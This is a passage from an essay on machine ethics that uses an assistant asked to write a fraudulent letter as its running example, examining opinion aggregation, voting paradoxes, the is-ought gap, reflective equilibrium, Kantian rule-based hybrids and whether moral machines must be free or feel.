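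How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely related they were. Training also had odd side effects, such as the same model losing some of its creative ability when Jo trained it on a game in which players guess what a hundred people said. The opinions studied were mostly about policy rather than right and wrong, so the result is only indirect evidence about moral machines.

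### Three groups vote on Karli's letter

Even with a perfect picture of public opinion, the builders of Karli's assistant would need a method of aggregating opinions into one decision, because the assistant must either write the letter or not. The following invented figures show how much that decision can depend on the method.

The assistant can refuse, offer an honest letter that asks Jan for a gift, or write the false promise. A strict group wants no involvement in Karli's plan. A helpful group wants the assistant to help her, honestly if possible. A hands-off group thinks an assistant should either do as it is told or refuse, without rewriting people's letters. Each group scores the options from 0 to 10.

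| Group | Share | Refuse | Honest letter | False promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Helpful | 35% | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Hands-off | 25% | 6 | 3 | 10 |

No option is the first choice of more than half the people. If the assistant picks the option with the most first choices, which is what people often mean by a majority vote, it refuses. If it picks the option with the highest average score, it offers the honest letter, which averages 7.05, compared with 6.2 for refusing and 3.9 for the false promise.

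A third policy is random sampling, in which the assistant picks one person at random and does what that person likes best. It will refuse 40% of the time, offer the honest letter 35% of the time and write the false promise 25% of the time. These rates match the population's first choices, but they also mean that the assistant helps with one fraud in four. Karli could also ask again, and if the assistant made a fresh draw each time, she would have a 76% chance of getting the false promise within five attempts.

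One might hope to find the fairest answer by comparing the options two at a time:

- Refusing beats the honest letter by 65% to 35%.
- The honest letter beats the false promise by 75% to 25%.
- The false promise beats refusing by 60% to 40%.

The majority preferences form a cycle, although each group's own ranking is consistent. If the assistant held two votes in a row, whoever chose the order would choose the result. For example, if the first vote were between refusal and the honest letter, refusal would win and then lose to the false promise.

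The voting-based system would not reveal this problem, because averaging everyone's weights gives each option a single score, and a ranking by score cannot contain a cycle. The proof that different voting rules agree therefore applies to the summary model, but may not apply to the people whose weights were averaged.

Another difficulty is that a losing option can affect which option wins. The Borda count gives each person's first choice two points and their second choice one. With all three options available, the honest letter wins with 1.10 points per person, against 1.05 for refusing and 0.85 for the false promise. Without the false promise, refusing beats the honest letter by 65% to 35%.

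The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet three reasonable conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. The second is that the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. The third is that no single person always gets their way. A better algorithm cannot remove this limit, so builders have to decide which condition to relax.

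Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the strict group pretended to hate the honest letter and gave it 0 instead of 7, the letter's average would fall to 4.25 and the assistant would refuse, as the group wanted.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined this weakness in the averaging method that the voting-based system uses. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with its own set of weights, and measured disagreement by the angle between the two sets. Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its proportional share of the disputes, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. By their formula, a minority of 30% wins nearly 30% of the disputes when the angle is 30 degrees, 26% at 90 degrees and only 13% at 150 degrees.

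If both groups misreport their preferences strategically, the outcome is either unstable or a complete victory for the majority. This result is less relevant to a website with a million unconnected users, because Feffer and colleagues assume that each group acts as one player.

They discuss picking one person at random as an alternative. This gives a minority its proportional share and gives nobody a reason to lie. But as Karli's case shows, it can also mean acting on choices that most people consider fraudulent.

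### Combining people's views and combining values

Each group in the example had already weighed honesty, Jan's loss and Karli's wishes before giving its scores. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) call this weighing *moral aggregation*, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision. *Social aggregation* combines different people's judgements. The Andersons' MedEthEx, which weighs a patient's autonomy against harm and benefit, uses moral aggregation, while the voting-based system uses social aggregation.

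Their example of moral aggregation is a program that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Keeping it has two points in its favour, since it is historically important and in the public domain, and one against, since it exposes the girl, who is now an adult and still alive. Removing it protects her but suppresses a historical document. The decision depends on how the program combines these points. If it counts favourable points, it keeps the photograph. If any serious objection can veto an option, neither option is acceptable.

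Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers cannot avoid such problems by asking the public, because this only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. Someone must still decide who has a say, how to measure their views and which voting method to use. The example of Karli's letter supports their argument, because the choice of method alone determined whether the assistant refused, offered an honest letter or sometimes wrote a dishonest one.

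They do not reject social aggregation. Noothigattu and colleagues quote one argument for it, that individuals' idiosyncratic moral mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group. This is plausible for random mistakes, but not for prejudices that most people share.

Baum and Slavkovik add that some decisions should not go to a vote. If someone wants their own phone to block nude pictures, it hardly matters what the majority thinks of nudity. The economist Amartya Sen gave the name liberalism to the condition that individuals decide some personal matters for themselves, and showed that it can conflict with other attractive conditions on voting. This condition gives Karli authority over how she spends her own money but not over Jan's, and one could argue that Jan, who is not in the conversation, has the strongest claim to a veto.

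### Who gets asked

The Moral Machine's users chose to visit the website, so they are not a representative sample. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe them as probably close to the internet-connected, technologically minded people who will be the first to buy self-driving cars. But the cars could also hit pedestrians who never go online, and the website could not collect their opinions.

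The number of respondents per country also varied widely, from 101 to 448,125 among the countries in the clusters. A system that gives every user equal weight, as the voting-based one does, would count the country with the most respondents over 4,000 times as heavily as the one with the fewest. Giving every country equal weight would instead make each respondent count for far more in countries with few respondents, so neither method is obviously fair.

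Respondents may not take the questions seriously. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) notes that someone might get bored halfway through a game or not realise that researchers will use the answers. She turned to a more careful but far smaller German study, in which about 200 people drove a car in virtual reality.

Collecting only a few answers from each person creates a subtler problem for minorities. Models often fill the gaps in one person's answers with the views of others, assuming that each person's values are drawn from a bell curve around the norm of their group. Sivill questions whether people's values cluster so neatly. If they do not, the method will pull people with unusual views towards the average, and may underrepresent the views of a minority within the group even before the votes are counted.

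A smaller electorate can sometimes be better. Some of Noothigattu's team helped apply their approach to a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who reportedly gave the questions a lot of thought. This works because it is fairly clear whom the decision affects, which is much less clear for a general-purpose assistant with users all over the world.

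### Dilemma polls as benchmarks

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that it is a mistake to use moral dilemmas to test whether a machine is ethical, as some researchers have proposed. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare the machine's answers with, and philosophers design dilemmas to have none. Philosophers use the trolley problem, for example, to expose conflicts between theories and intuitions.

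A car that scored well against the Moral Machine's data would make decisions that match the average opinion of visitors to the Moral Machine website. LaCroix and Luccioni worry that its manufacturer would advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's car, and that customers would trust it more than they should. They also argue that no benchmark of ethics is possible, partly because philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts to measure, and partly because a machine will meet rare situations that no test covered. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, which forces people to specify whose values they mean.

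Their objection to dilemma polls is convincing, but it has less force against measures like Russo's, which don't need a correct answer because they are meant only to show how closely a machine matches a particular group of people. Their recommendation would only require the researchers to name that group, in this case commenters on one Reddit forum.

### Learning a community's values by watching it

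Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, suggest that instead of asking people questions, machines could learn a community's values as children do, by observing how the people around them behave.

They tested the idea with a cooking game. Two players make onion soup in separate halves of a kitchen, and one has to walk much further for onions. The other player can help by passing onions across, but loses time and therefore points. The researchers recruited 190 White and 110 Latino Americans, because earlier studies had found Latinos to be more collectivist. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14.

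The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, the method that EMOTE extended, to train one agent on each group. The agent that learned from Latino players valued the other player having an onion more highly. Without further training, it also valued sharing more in six new kitchen layouts.

In a different task, the agents received a regular income and could donate some of it to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often, which suggests that the agents had learned something more general than how to pass onions. But the researchers supplied the link between the tasks by specifying that "the other player has an onion" in the first task corresponded to "the other agent has money" in the donation task.

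Watching people avoids some of the problems of polls, such as forced choices and bored respondents, but relying on group averages is still a problem. Latino and White people varied much more within each group than the two groups differed on average, so an agent that treated everyone like the average member of their group would often be wrong about individuals.

The values also changed quickly. After a computer-controlled player helped the participants in the second round, they shared far more in the third, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. An agent that had learned from the third round might have reached a different conclusion about the same communities.

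Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the stakes were low, since generous players gave up only a few points in a one-minute game, and that real choices are often less clear-cut. Karli's case raises a further difficulty. An agent that watched people borrow money from their friends would learn how often they repay it, but it would learn that the community disapproves of not repaying only if it also watched how others treated people who didn't.

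## Whether what people think can tell a machine what it ought to do

Most people would condemn Karli's false promise, and a descriptive machine could easily learn this. It is harder to say why their disapproval should settle what her assistant ought to do. In 1740, David Hume complained that writers on morality moved from claims about what *is* the case to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining how. Philosophers usually conclude from this that purely factual premises cannot entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that every method by which AI learns values from data faces this problem, because records of human choices, rankings and corrections only describe what people did.

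### From an opinion to an obligation

Ancient infanticide is a clear example. Sagar (2025), in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, recounts a dialogue in which Hume has a traveller describe a country whose people approve of killing infants, among other outrages. The traveller then reveals that he has been describing the ancient Greeks and Romans. Suppose someone in such a society had trained a machine like Delphi on its citizens' opinions. The case for following its verdict would go like this:

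1. Most people here judge that abandoning an unwanted newborn is acceptable.
2. The machine predicts their judgements accurately.
3. Therefore, abandoning an unwanted newborn is acceptable.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. The argument needs a further premise to connect opinion with morality, such as "whatever most people judge acceptable is acceptable". That premise is itself a moral claim, and collecting more opinions could not establish it. A second poll might find that most people think the majority is always right about morality, but this would only be another fact about what they think. The premise also seems false, since it implies that infanticide really was acceptable there. A machine that predicted opinions more accurately would just classify infanticide as acceptable more reliably.

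Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi slips from describing morality to prescribing it, a step that relies on an unstated premise. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, consider the premise that machines ought to have our values no matter what. They accept that it would complete the argument, but ask what facts could justify it.

They also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users. Better training data might have prevented that failure, but deciding which data are better requires a moral standard. Training the machine on philosophers' opinions would not be enough either. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that irrelevant factors sway professional ethicists' judgements about as much as other people's, which is better support for this point than Hooker and Kim offered in 2018. Even if ethicists had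 no biases, a record of their opinions would only show what they think a machine ought to do.

*The Specification Trap* adds that someone who ranks one answer above another may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing whim, social conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to manipulate the AI. It concludes that no amount of further data can resolve this ambiguity. That conclusion seems too strong, because researchers could often discover a misunderstanding by asking the person. But more data cannot show whether a sincere commitment, such as the ancient parents may have had, is correct.

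AI systems seem to find the is-ought objection persuasive. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), debaters argued from three positions about knowledge while an adjudicator ruled on objections. Opponents raised the is-ought gap against every debater's moral claims, and the adjudicator upheld the objection in nearly every case. In one case, a debater had supplied a premise to bridge the gap, but the adjudicator ruled that the debater had not justified it. These rulings are only weak evidence that the objection is sound, since the adjudicator may have upheld it because it recognised a famous argument.

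### Shared feelings are facts too

A Smithian machine faces a version of the same problem, even though it does not count votes. It concludes that the false promise is wrong because it predicts that an impartial spectator would share Jan's resentment. What a spectator would feel is also a fact about people, even if the spectator is imaginary. If custom had dulled a whole society's reaction to infanticide, the spectator its members imagined would probably react no more strongly than they did.

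Smith recognised the danger, and named custom and fashion as the main causes of the conflicting moral opinions of different ages and nations. He thought that people brought up amid violence and dishonesty still have some sense that such conduct is improper, but lose "all sense of its dreadful enormity". The same could happen to a machine trained on what they wrote. However, Smith argued that custom has less power over morals than over taste, because moral feelings rest on the strongest passions in human nature, and that custom can warp these feelings but not entirely pervert them.

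His own writing gives this some support. In the same chapter, Smith called enslaved Africans "nations of heroes" and their captors "the refuse of the jails of Europe", at a time when slavery was legal in Britain's colonies. Someone who thinks as Smith recommended can therefore reject what the law and many of his contemporaries accept. But many slave owners had clear consciences, and the theory has to explain why Smith's reaction was the correct one.

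Sagar doubts that what people think can establish what ought to be done. Hume compared different moral codes to the Rhine and the Rhône, which flow in opposite directions but rise in the same mountains and are driven by the same gravity. He thought that all moral judgements likewise come from a concern for what is useful or agreeable. Sagar imagines a critic from the Rhine, where people use the river to care for infants, who learns that people on the Rhône use theirs to drown them. Hearing that both customs have the same source would not reassure the critic, who would have approved of the drownings if born beside the other river. Sagar concludes that neither Hume nor Smith adequately explains how moral judgements can have authority if they depend on accidents such as where someone is born.

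The choice of training data affects a machine's moral judgments much as the community a person happens to be born into affects theirs. Two copies of the same Smithian program, each trained on the writing of a different one of these communities, could reach opposite verdicts by the same method.

A Smithian could reply that "wrong" means "what an informed and impartial spectator would resent", so there is no gap between what the spectator would resent and what is wrong. The machine's builders would then have to specify the spectator. One who understood what the infant suffered, and was impartial between parent and child, would presumably resent the killing. But the builders would have to justify requiring that knowledge and impartiality, and they could not do so just by reporting what people on the Rhône feel.

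### Judgements as evidence

The argument about infanticide is a problem for anyone who wants to ignore people's judgements altogether, because its case against majority opinion as a standard relies on the moral judgement that infanticide is wrong. Hume's point is that facts about what people think cannot prove a moral conclusion. They might still be evidence for one, as testimony can be evidence even though witnesses are sometimes mistaken.

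John Rawls developed a method along these lines, which he called reflective equilibrium. It starts with considered judgements, which people make calmly, with adequate information and without a personal stake. One then looks for general principles that account for these judgements. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, one revises whichever seems less secure, and repeats this until they fit. As *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) explains, *wide* reflective equilibrium also brings in scientific and philosophical theories, which can give the judgements and principles independent support.

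For example, one might begin with the judgements that Karli's letter is wrong and that a misleading letter luring Jan to a surprise party is fine. The principle "never deceive anyone" explains why Karli's letter is wrong, but it also rules out the party letter. The judgement about the party letter seems more secure than the principle, so one might change the principle to "never deceive people to get what they would otherwise refuse you". This would rule out bluffing at poker, which also seems fine, presumably because the players have agreed to it. The next version would have to mention consent.

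*Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) proposes designing alignment algorithms around this method. It argues that large language models now make it possible for AI to understand and apply abstract moral rules, which some earlier researchers had doubted, and that a machine could therefore adjust principles and particular judgements to each other. Delphi's hybrid with Gert's rules covers only part of this process, because it can discard conflicting judgements about the case at hand but never revises the rules.

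A machine might also reach equilibrium too easily. *Justice After Identity* warns that language models may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains", or resort to abstractions that leave unsettled whose interests must give way. Asked to balance Karli's interests against Jan's, a model might recommend "honest communication that respects everyone involved". Few people would object to that advice, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should warn Jan.

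Even a real equilibrium does not prove that a person's principles are right, since people who start from different judgements may end up with different principles. Someone from the Rhône might reconcile his approval of drowning infants with everything else he believed. But the method gives him more chances to notice a conflict than a machine that only predicts his opinions would.

### Informing a decision and making it legitimate

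In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the Moral Machine's creators argue against turning the website's results directly into policy or programming them into cars. They want crowdsourcing to supplement opinion polls and public comment periods, which already help policymakers learn what people think.

They also suggest that policymakers could use public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. The German ethics commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The Behavioral Scientist article interprets this as an attempt to combine two contradictory opinions that different experts held.

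A poll that only informs policymakers avoids the is-ought objection. They may learn from it that a policy will cause anger, and if they also believe they ought to avoid causing needless anger, they have a reason to consider the poll. But a poll used as a tiebreaker determines the outcome. The voting-based system, which some of the Moral Machine's creators also helped to design, would use the website's data to choose whom a car hits, so it needs a stronger justification than a poll that only informs policymakers.

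Legitimacy might connect what people think to what a machine ought to do. When people reasonably disagree but need a common policy, a fair procedure can give them a reason to accept the result even if they think it is mistaken. Suppose a town votes on whether its bars should close at eleven or at midnight. The losers should respect the vote even if nobody believes the majority has discovered the morally correct closing time, because otherwise one side would be imposing its view on the other. *Justice After Identity* takes a related position, describing alignment as a question of justified governance and human preferences as evidence that bears on it.

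This reply still relies on a moral premise, roughly that people ought to settle reasonable disagreements by fair procedures. That premise is much easier to accept than the claim that the majority is always right. It also does not support infanticide, because a procedure that ignores the interests of the newborns it affects is hardly fair.

But legitimacy justifies only some uses of opinion data. Visitors to the Moral Machine were not voting in an election. Karli's letter is also a poor subject for a vote, because Jan has not agreed to let a majority decide who gets Jan's money. A better subject would be whether an assistant that refuses to write such a letter should also warn the intended victim, since decent people could disagree about that. Someone still has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and a poll cannot do this unless people have already decided whose answers to count.

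### How a Kantian would notice a mistake

Kantian machines test the principle behind an action instead of asking what people think of it, but their builders still need a way to tell whether the test works. Singh writes that her tests of faithfulness to Kant are "derived from moral intuition and philosophical literature". She rejected the logical reading of contradiction because it cannot prohibit the killing in Korsgaard's example of the sleepless mother, a killing she calls "clearly wrong". That judgement about a particular case helped determine which version of Kant's theory she programmed.

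Some mistakes can be found without moral judgement. Singh discovered by logic alone that her axiom led to inconsistency if it covered badly formed maxims. Ordinary facts are enough to refute Olson's premise that a single false promise destroys everyone's trust. But if a system was consistent, assumed nothing false, and forbade all borrowing, its logic would not reveal a fault. People would object because they already believe that honest borrowing is permissible.

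In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) raise this problem for any machine that is supposed to detect moral facts. They compare such a machine to a microscope. We could verify its answers only by checking whether they fitted our other values, principles and cases, or by putting them through reflective equilibrium. Frank and Klincewicz ask whether we should then trust the machine more than our own careful conclusions. They compare a machine that only simulates human moral judgement to a weather-forecasting model. This kind of machine is easier to check, because we can compare its output with what people say, but a perfect score would not show that the people were right.

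Kantians can reply that checking a principle against people's judgements is different from deriving it from them. We test a new calculator on sums whose answers we already know, but our believing those answers does not make them true. On this view, intuitions help to show whether Singh's code captures Kant's principle, but the principle gets its authority from reason.

This is a good reply, but people agree about which sums are correct. When a Kantian machine gives a surprising answer, someone has to decide whether to blame the code, the factual assumptions, the maxim, the principle or their own judgement. In the example of the man who wants to marry a man, Kantians reworded the maxim, and they probably would not have looked for a better wording if they had not already thought the marriage permissible. Deciding what to revise in such cases looks much like reflective equilibrium.

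Still, a formal test can contradict opinions as well as depend on them. Singh explains that the sleepless mother wills to be alive, since she must be alive to sleep. If every mother killed her noisy children, this mother's own mother might have killed her as an infant. A machine that used this argument could have output a judgment against infanticide even when an ancient consensus favoured it, whereas a machine trained to predict that consensus would have repeated it.

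### A hybrid of principles and learned facts

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, reports growing interest in combining ethical theories, although technical work often ignores the normative side of alignment. In the design by Kim and colleagues, ethical principles written in logic determine what would have to be true for an action to be ethical, and machine learning models estimate whether it is true. People's beliefs and values can be among the facts, but learning "does none of the normative work".

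This division is stricter than the one in Delphi's hybrid, where learned moral judgements can outweigh the rules. It is also stricter than an earlier proposal to let a machine learn from observed behaviour within limits set by ethical rules. Kim and colleagues ask what the machine would learn within those limits. If it learned norms, the is-ought problem would return, and if it learned only facts, it would need principles to reach moral judgements from them.

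The hybrid evaluates *action plans*, which state an action and the agent's reasons for it. It uses the principles Hooker and Kim proposed in 2018, each of which turns a plan into a "test proposition" about the world.

| Principle | A plan is ethical only if | Facts a learned model could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The agent could rationally believe that the reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way | How people would respond if the action became common |
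| Autonomy | The agent is not forced to believe that the plan conflicts with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent | What other people plan to do |
| Utility | The agent could rationally believe that no other action that passes the first two tests would do more good overall | What people want and expect, and what is likely to happen |

In one of their examples, someone sees watches on open display in a shop and considers stealing one. The hybrid would evaluate the theft as follows:

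1. **State the plan.** The agent would like an item on display and can get away with stealing it, and therefore will steal it. The plan mentions "an item" because the fact that it is a watch plays no part in the justification.
2. **Derive the test proposition.** The thief must be able to believe that everyone with these reasons could steal while the thief still wanted an item, could still get away with taking it, and took it.
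3. **Find the facts.** Researchers could ask shop owners how they would react if theft became widespread. The owners would presumably install security measures.
4. **Reach a verdict.** The thief could no longer expect to get away with it, so the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

In symbols, the proposition in step 2 is

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)).

Here *C* stands for the reasons, *A* for the action and *a* for the thief. The arrow means that a person takes the reasons to justify the action, *P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that".

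The shop owners' answers are evidence about what they would do. The owners are not asked whether stealing is wrong; that verdict comes from applying the principle to their answers.

Moral opinions can matter in the same indirect way. In some countries, drivers think it wrong to push into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap, while in others they expect it and make room. Where drivers disapprove, they aren't prepared for the move and it may cause an accident, so a self-driving car does more good by waiting. Where drivers expect the move, the same principle might permit it. Kim and colleagues use popular opinion to predict what will happen on the road, without assuming that the majority is right.

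Hooker returned to the design in a position paper for *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024). He proposes that a separate system evaluate the test propositions offline, so that the machine contains only approved plans. He also argues that the logic needs no special machinery for exceptions, because a plan already includes the circumstances that justify it. Powers, by contrast, suggested that a Kantian machine might use non-monotonic logic.

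### The hybrid and Karli's letter

Karli plans to make a promise she does not intend to keep because she wants money and can get it that way. Her plan should not mention travel if she thinks any other use for the money would have justified the lie equally well. Leaving travel out helps with the worry that her maxim might pass if only travellers lied. A learned model would estimate what lenders would do if everyone who needed money made false promises. If lenders would stop believing such promises, Karli's plan fails the generalisation test. Using this estimate improves on Olson's rule about trust, which is too strict.

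But suppose the model showed that people lend to friends out of affection, and would keep lending even if they expected to lose the money. Karli's plan would then still work if everyone followed it, so it would pass. The autonomy test might not catch it either, because a lie that persuades Jan to lend doesn't conflict with Jan's lending. The machine would find a conflict only if it checked the lie against another plan that Jan couldn't carry out without the money, such as paying next month's rent. If Jan were rich, there might be no such plan. Someone would have to decide whether "lend only to people who mean to repay me" was a plan the machine must respect, and how to write it in logic.

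Stating the plan therefore still needs human judgement more than any other step. Kim and colleagues say the plan should give the most general conditions that the agent believes justify the action, but an agent may not know or admit what those are. For example, Karli could tell her assistant that she only wants help with a letter.

Deciding what someone can rationally believe also takes judgement. In another of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows close behind. They conclude that the driver should brake, because the driver can believe that the car behind might avoid a crash, even if this is improbable. They also hold that the driver cannot believe that failing to brake is compatible with the pedestrian's plans. But the pedestrian might jump clear. Suppose a learned model gave the car behind a 20% chance of stopping in time and the pedestrian a 5% chance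 of escaping. The logic needs a yes or no for each, and the model cannot determine what the cutoff should be.

Learned facts can also reflect prejudice. A model trained on biased lending records might wrongly predict that one group of borrowers rarely repays, and the logic would carry that error into the verdict.

Kim and colleagues did not build the system, and they explicitly left the defence of their three principles to other work. A useful experiment would vary facts and opinions separately and compare the hybrid with two other machines, a Kantian one with a fixed list of facts and one trained only on people's verdicts. If drivers in a town began to expect cars to push into traffic, the hybrid should change its verdict on pushing in, but the Kantian machine would probably keep its old verdict. If most people came to approve of cheating lenders, but lenders still relied on promises, the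 hybrid should continue to prohibit the false promise, whereas a machine retrained on the new opinions would start to permit it.

The experiment should also have several people write the action plans independently. If the verdicts depended on who wrote the plan, much of the moral judgment would be coming from the writers. The experiment should compare reasons as well as verdicts, as *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) does for people and language models, because two judges can agree about a case for quite different reasons. The hybrid ought to do well in this comparison, since a failed test proposition shows what is wrong with a plan. But if a machine trained only on verdicts gave equally good reasons and resisted corrupt opinions equally well, there would be little point in adding the logic.

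## Whether a moral machine must be free or able to feel

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, including a child he could easily cheat. His conduct conforms to duty even if he is honest only because it is good for business. But Kant thought it has moral worth only if he acts *from* duty, meaning because it is right. Similarly, when an assistant refuses to write Karli's letter, Jan keeps the money, as morality requires, but the refusal may not be a moral act.

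Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines that Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did wrong depends partly on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe, a human or an AI system. Whether a machine can do what morality requires is therefore a separate question from whether it can be a moral agent. Several well-known objections to moral machines concern only agency.

### Tonkens's dilemma

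In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that nobody could build a Kantian moral agent without violating Kant's ethics. White's *Autonomous Reboot* sets out the argument and replies to it. For Kant, a moral agent must be rational and free, and Tonkens took this to mean that it must sometimes be able to act immorally. Machine ethicists want a robot that always acts well because its rules determine everything it does. Tonkens concluded that such a robot would not be a Kantian agent.

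If designers built a free machine, they would be making it to serve human purposes, and Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids treating a rational being merely as a means. They would also be asking the machine to follow rules that they broke by creating it, which Tonkens called hypocritical. The machine would have dignity and a claim to rights, which he assumed machine ethicists did not want to grant. In the worst case, it would conclude that it should never have existed and regard its own existence as "morally abhorrent".

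A robot that reliably follows moral rules seems to fall short of Kant's standard because someone else gave it those rules, and probably not because it is unable to do wrong. Kant thought that God's "holy will" cannot depart from the moral law, and he did not count this as a defect.

White replies that Tonkens's idea of autonomy is too thin. Kant modelled the autonomous person on a sovereign who makes laws and lives under them. This person acts as a member of a "kingdom of ends", an ideal community whose members all make its laws and never treat one another merely as means. White argues that dignity comes from taking this community's aims as one's own, and that a machine could do so. He answers the worry about self-disgust with Kant's remark that someone who obeys his conscience has done all that anyone can demand of him. He concludes that the machine need not abhor its own existence if its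 builders act in good conscience and let it exist as an end in itself.

White also revives an argument that Laslo Versenyi published in 1974. Versenyi started from the same two formulas as Tonkens and concluded that people may have a duty to build moral robots. He argued that the moral law applies to rational beings whatever their bodies are made of, and that people who could create such beings but declined would be neglecting one of their natural gifts.

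White is right that people can make a free machine without treating it merely as a means. Parents who hope their children will help on the farm do not wrong them, provided they also raise them to lead their own lives. White's appeal to conscience is weaker, because sincere builders might be blameless and still have done something wrong. Versenyi's conclusion is too strong, because Kant's duty to develop one's talents leaves people to choose which talents to develop.

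None of this helps someone who wants an assistant, because an assistant whose makers treated it as an end in itself could refuse to write any letters, including honest ones.

### Keeping machines from becoming persons

One way to avoid the dilemma is not to create free machines. Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker defend this option in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, eds., 2022). They point out that robots become less useful as they approach personhood, because it is wrong to exploit persons. They then ask whether people may deliberately keep robots from becoming persons.

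Benossi and Bernecker first argue that robots could not meet Kant's standard. They take autonomy to mean that people make the moral law binding on themselves but do not invent it. They think a robot's rules come from what Kant called "an alien hand", whether a programmer writes them or the robot learns them from data.

Benossi and Bernecker then apply two of Kant's tests to the policy of preventing robots from becoming moral persons. The policy passes the universalisation test because one can imagine and will a world in which everyone follows it. It also respects humanity, because robots have no rational nature to degrade. Preventing a child from becoming a moral person would fail both tests. Animals will never take part in moral legislation, but they have preferences and things can go well or badly for them. Benossi and Bernecker deny that this is true of robots.

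Kant's ethics would still limit what people do with robots. One argument is that an army that lets autonomous robots kill people disregards the dignity of those people, even if it spares its own soldiers the trauma of killing.

Their permission depends on the premise that robots have no potential for rational agency. If a machine did have that potential, their remarks about children suggest that people would need a good reason to hold it back. But the argument seems sufficient for an ordinary assistant, whose makers can avoid wronging a free machine by not making one. That leaves the other half of Tonkens's dilemma, in which the machine follows Kantian rules without being a Kantian agent.

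### Following the theory without being an agent

Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that Kantian machines are not feasible. They give three arguments:

- **Duty.** A machine does what its programmers command, so at best it resembles the prudent shopkeeper.
- **The categorical imperative.** Kant's imperative commands unconditionally. Code tells a machine what to do to reach some goal, usually the user's happiness, so an imperative in code becomes a hypothetical one, of the form "if you want this, do that".
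- **Freedom.** Kant thought people could act independently of natural causes, and a machine cannot go beyond its programming.

The first and third arguments are fair descriptions of Kant's requirements for agency. The second rests on a confusion between the reason for building a machine and what the machine computes. A company might install Olson's logic in an assistant to keep its customers happy, but the logic would still forbid Karli's false promise however unhappy that made her. Manna and Nath themselves propose a "Kantian ethical performer" that people would judge by its usefulness, though they say little about how it would work.

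Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that machines cannot be Kantian agents but argues that they can still have a Kantian design. A child who tells the truth because her parents insist on it does the right thing before she understands why. We can also say that a sniffer dog performed badly when it missed a bag of drugs without blaming the dog. Sanwoolu therefore distinguishes holding a machine morally accountable from making it morally constrained. A machine can apply the universalisation test and act on the result even if it cannot act from duty.

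This answers the philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who, as Sanwoolu recounts, argued that duty-based standards do not apply to AI because only moral agents have duties. Even if the assistant has no duty to refuse Karli, its makers have a duty not to supply a tool for defrauding Jan, and they can fulfil it by programming the assistant to refuse.

Sanwoolu is less convincing about how the machine would find its maxims. In one example, someone has promised Toby $5,000 under duress. A person with good judgement would see that the threat matters and revise the maxim "always keep promises" to allow for it. Sanwoolu suggests that language models have something equivalent to this judgement, because their "attention" mechanism weighs how words in a text bear on one another. The paper illustrates this with a model's ability to distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down".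 But recognising that a threat undermines a promise takes much more than recognising what a word means.

Sanwoolu also asked Gemini, Google's language model, to test the maxim of Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini generated a maxim about wasting energy and classified it as failing. When Sanwoolu asked for other maxims, Gemini produced one that probably failed, one that could go either way, and one that would probably pass, in which Harry uses the oven "this one time" and intends to do better later. The results varied even though Harry's action stayed the same, and the maxim most likely to pass relied on a common excuse. Sanwoolu notes that Gemini's answers mostly concerned what would happen if everyone used such ovens, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in Harry's will. This was an informal trial of a 2024 model that nobody had trained for the task, so it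 is weak evidence of what a purpose-built system could do.

### Kant's need for feeling

A machine might follow moral rules perfectly and still feel nothing. This is an obvious worry about a Smithian machine, and Tomczak conceded that true sympathy requires emotion. It is a more surprising objection to a Kantian machine, because Kant based morality on reason. But in another chapter of the same collection, the philosopher Dieter Schönecker argues that Kant's ethics needs feeling too:

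1. A perfectly good being would do what is right without needing a command. Humans have desires that pull the other way, so they experience the moral law as a command.
2. They do not deduce that this command binds them. They recognise it through a feeling of respect for the law.
3. Computers have no feelings.
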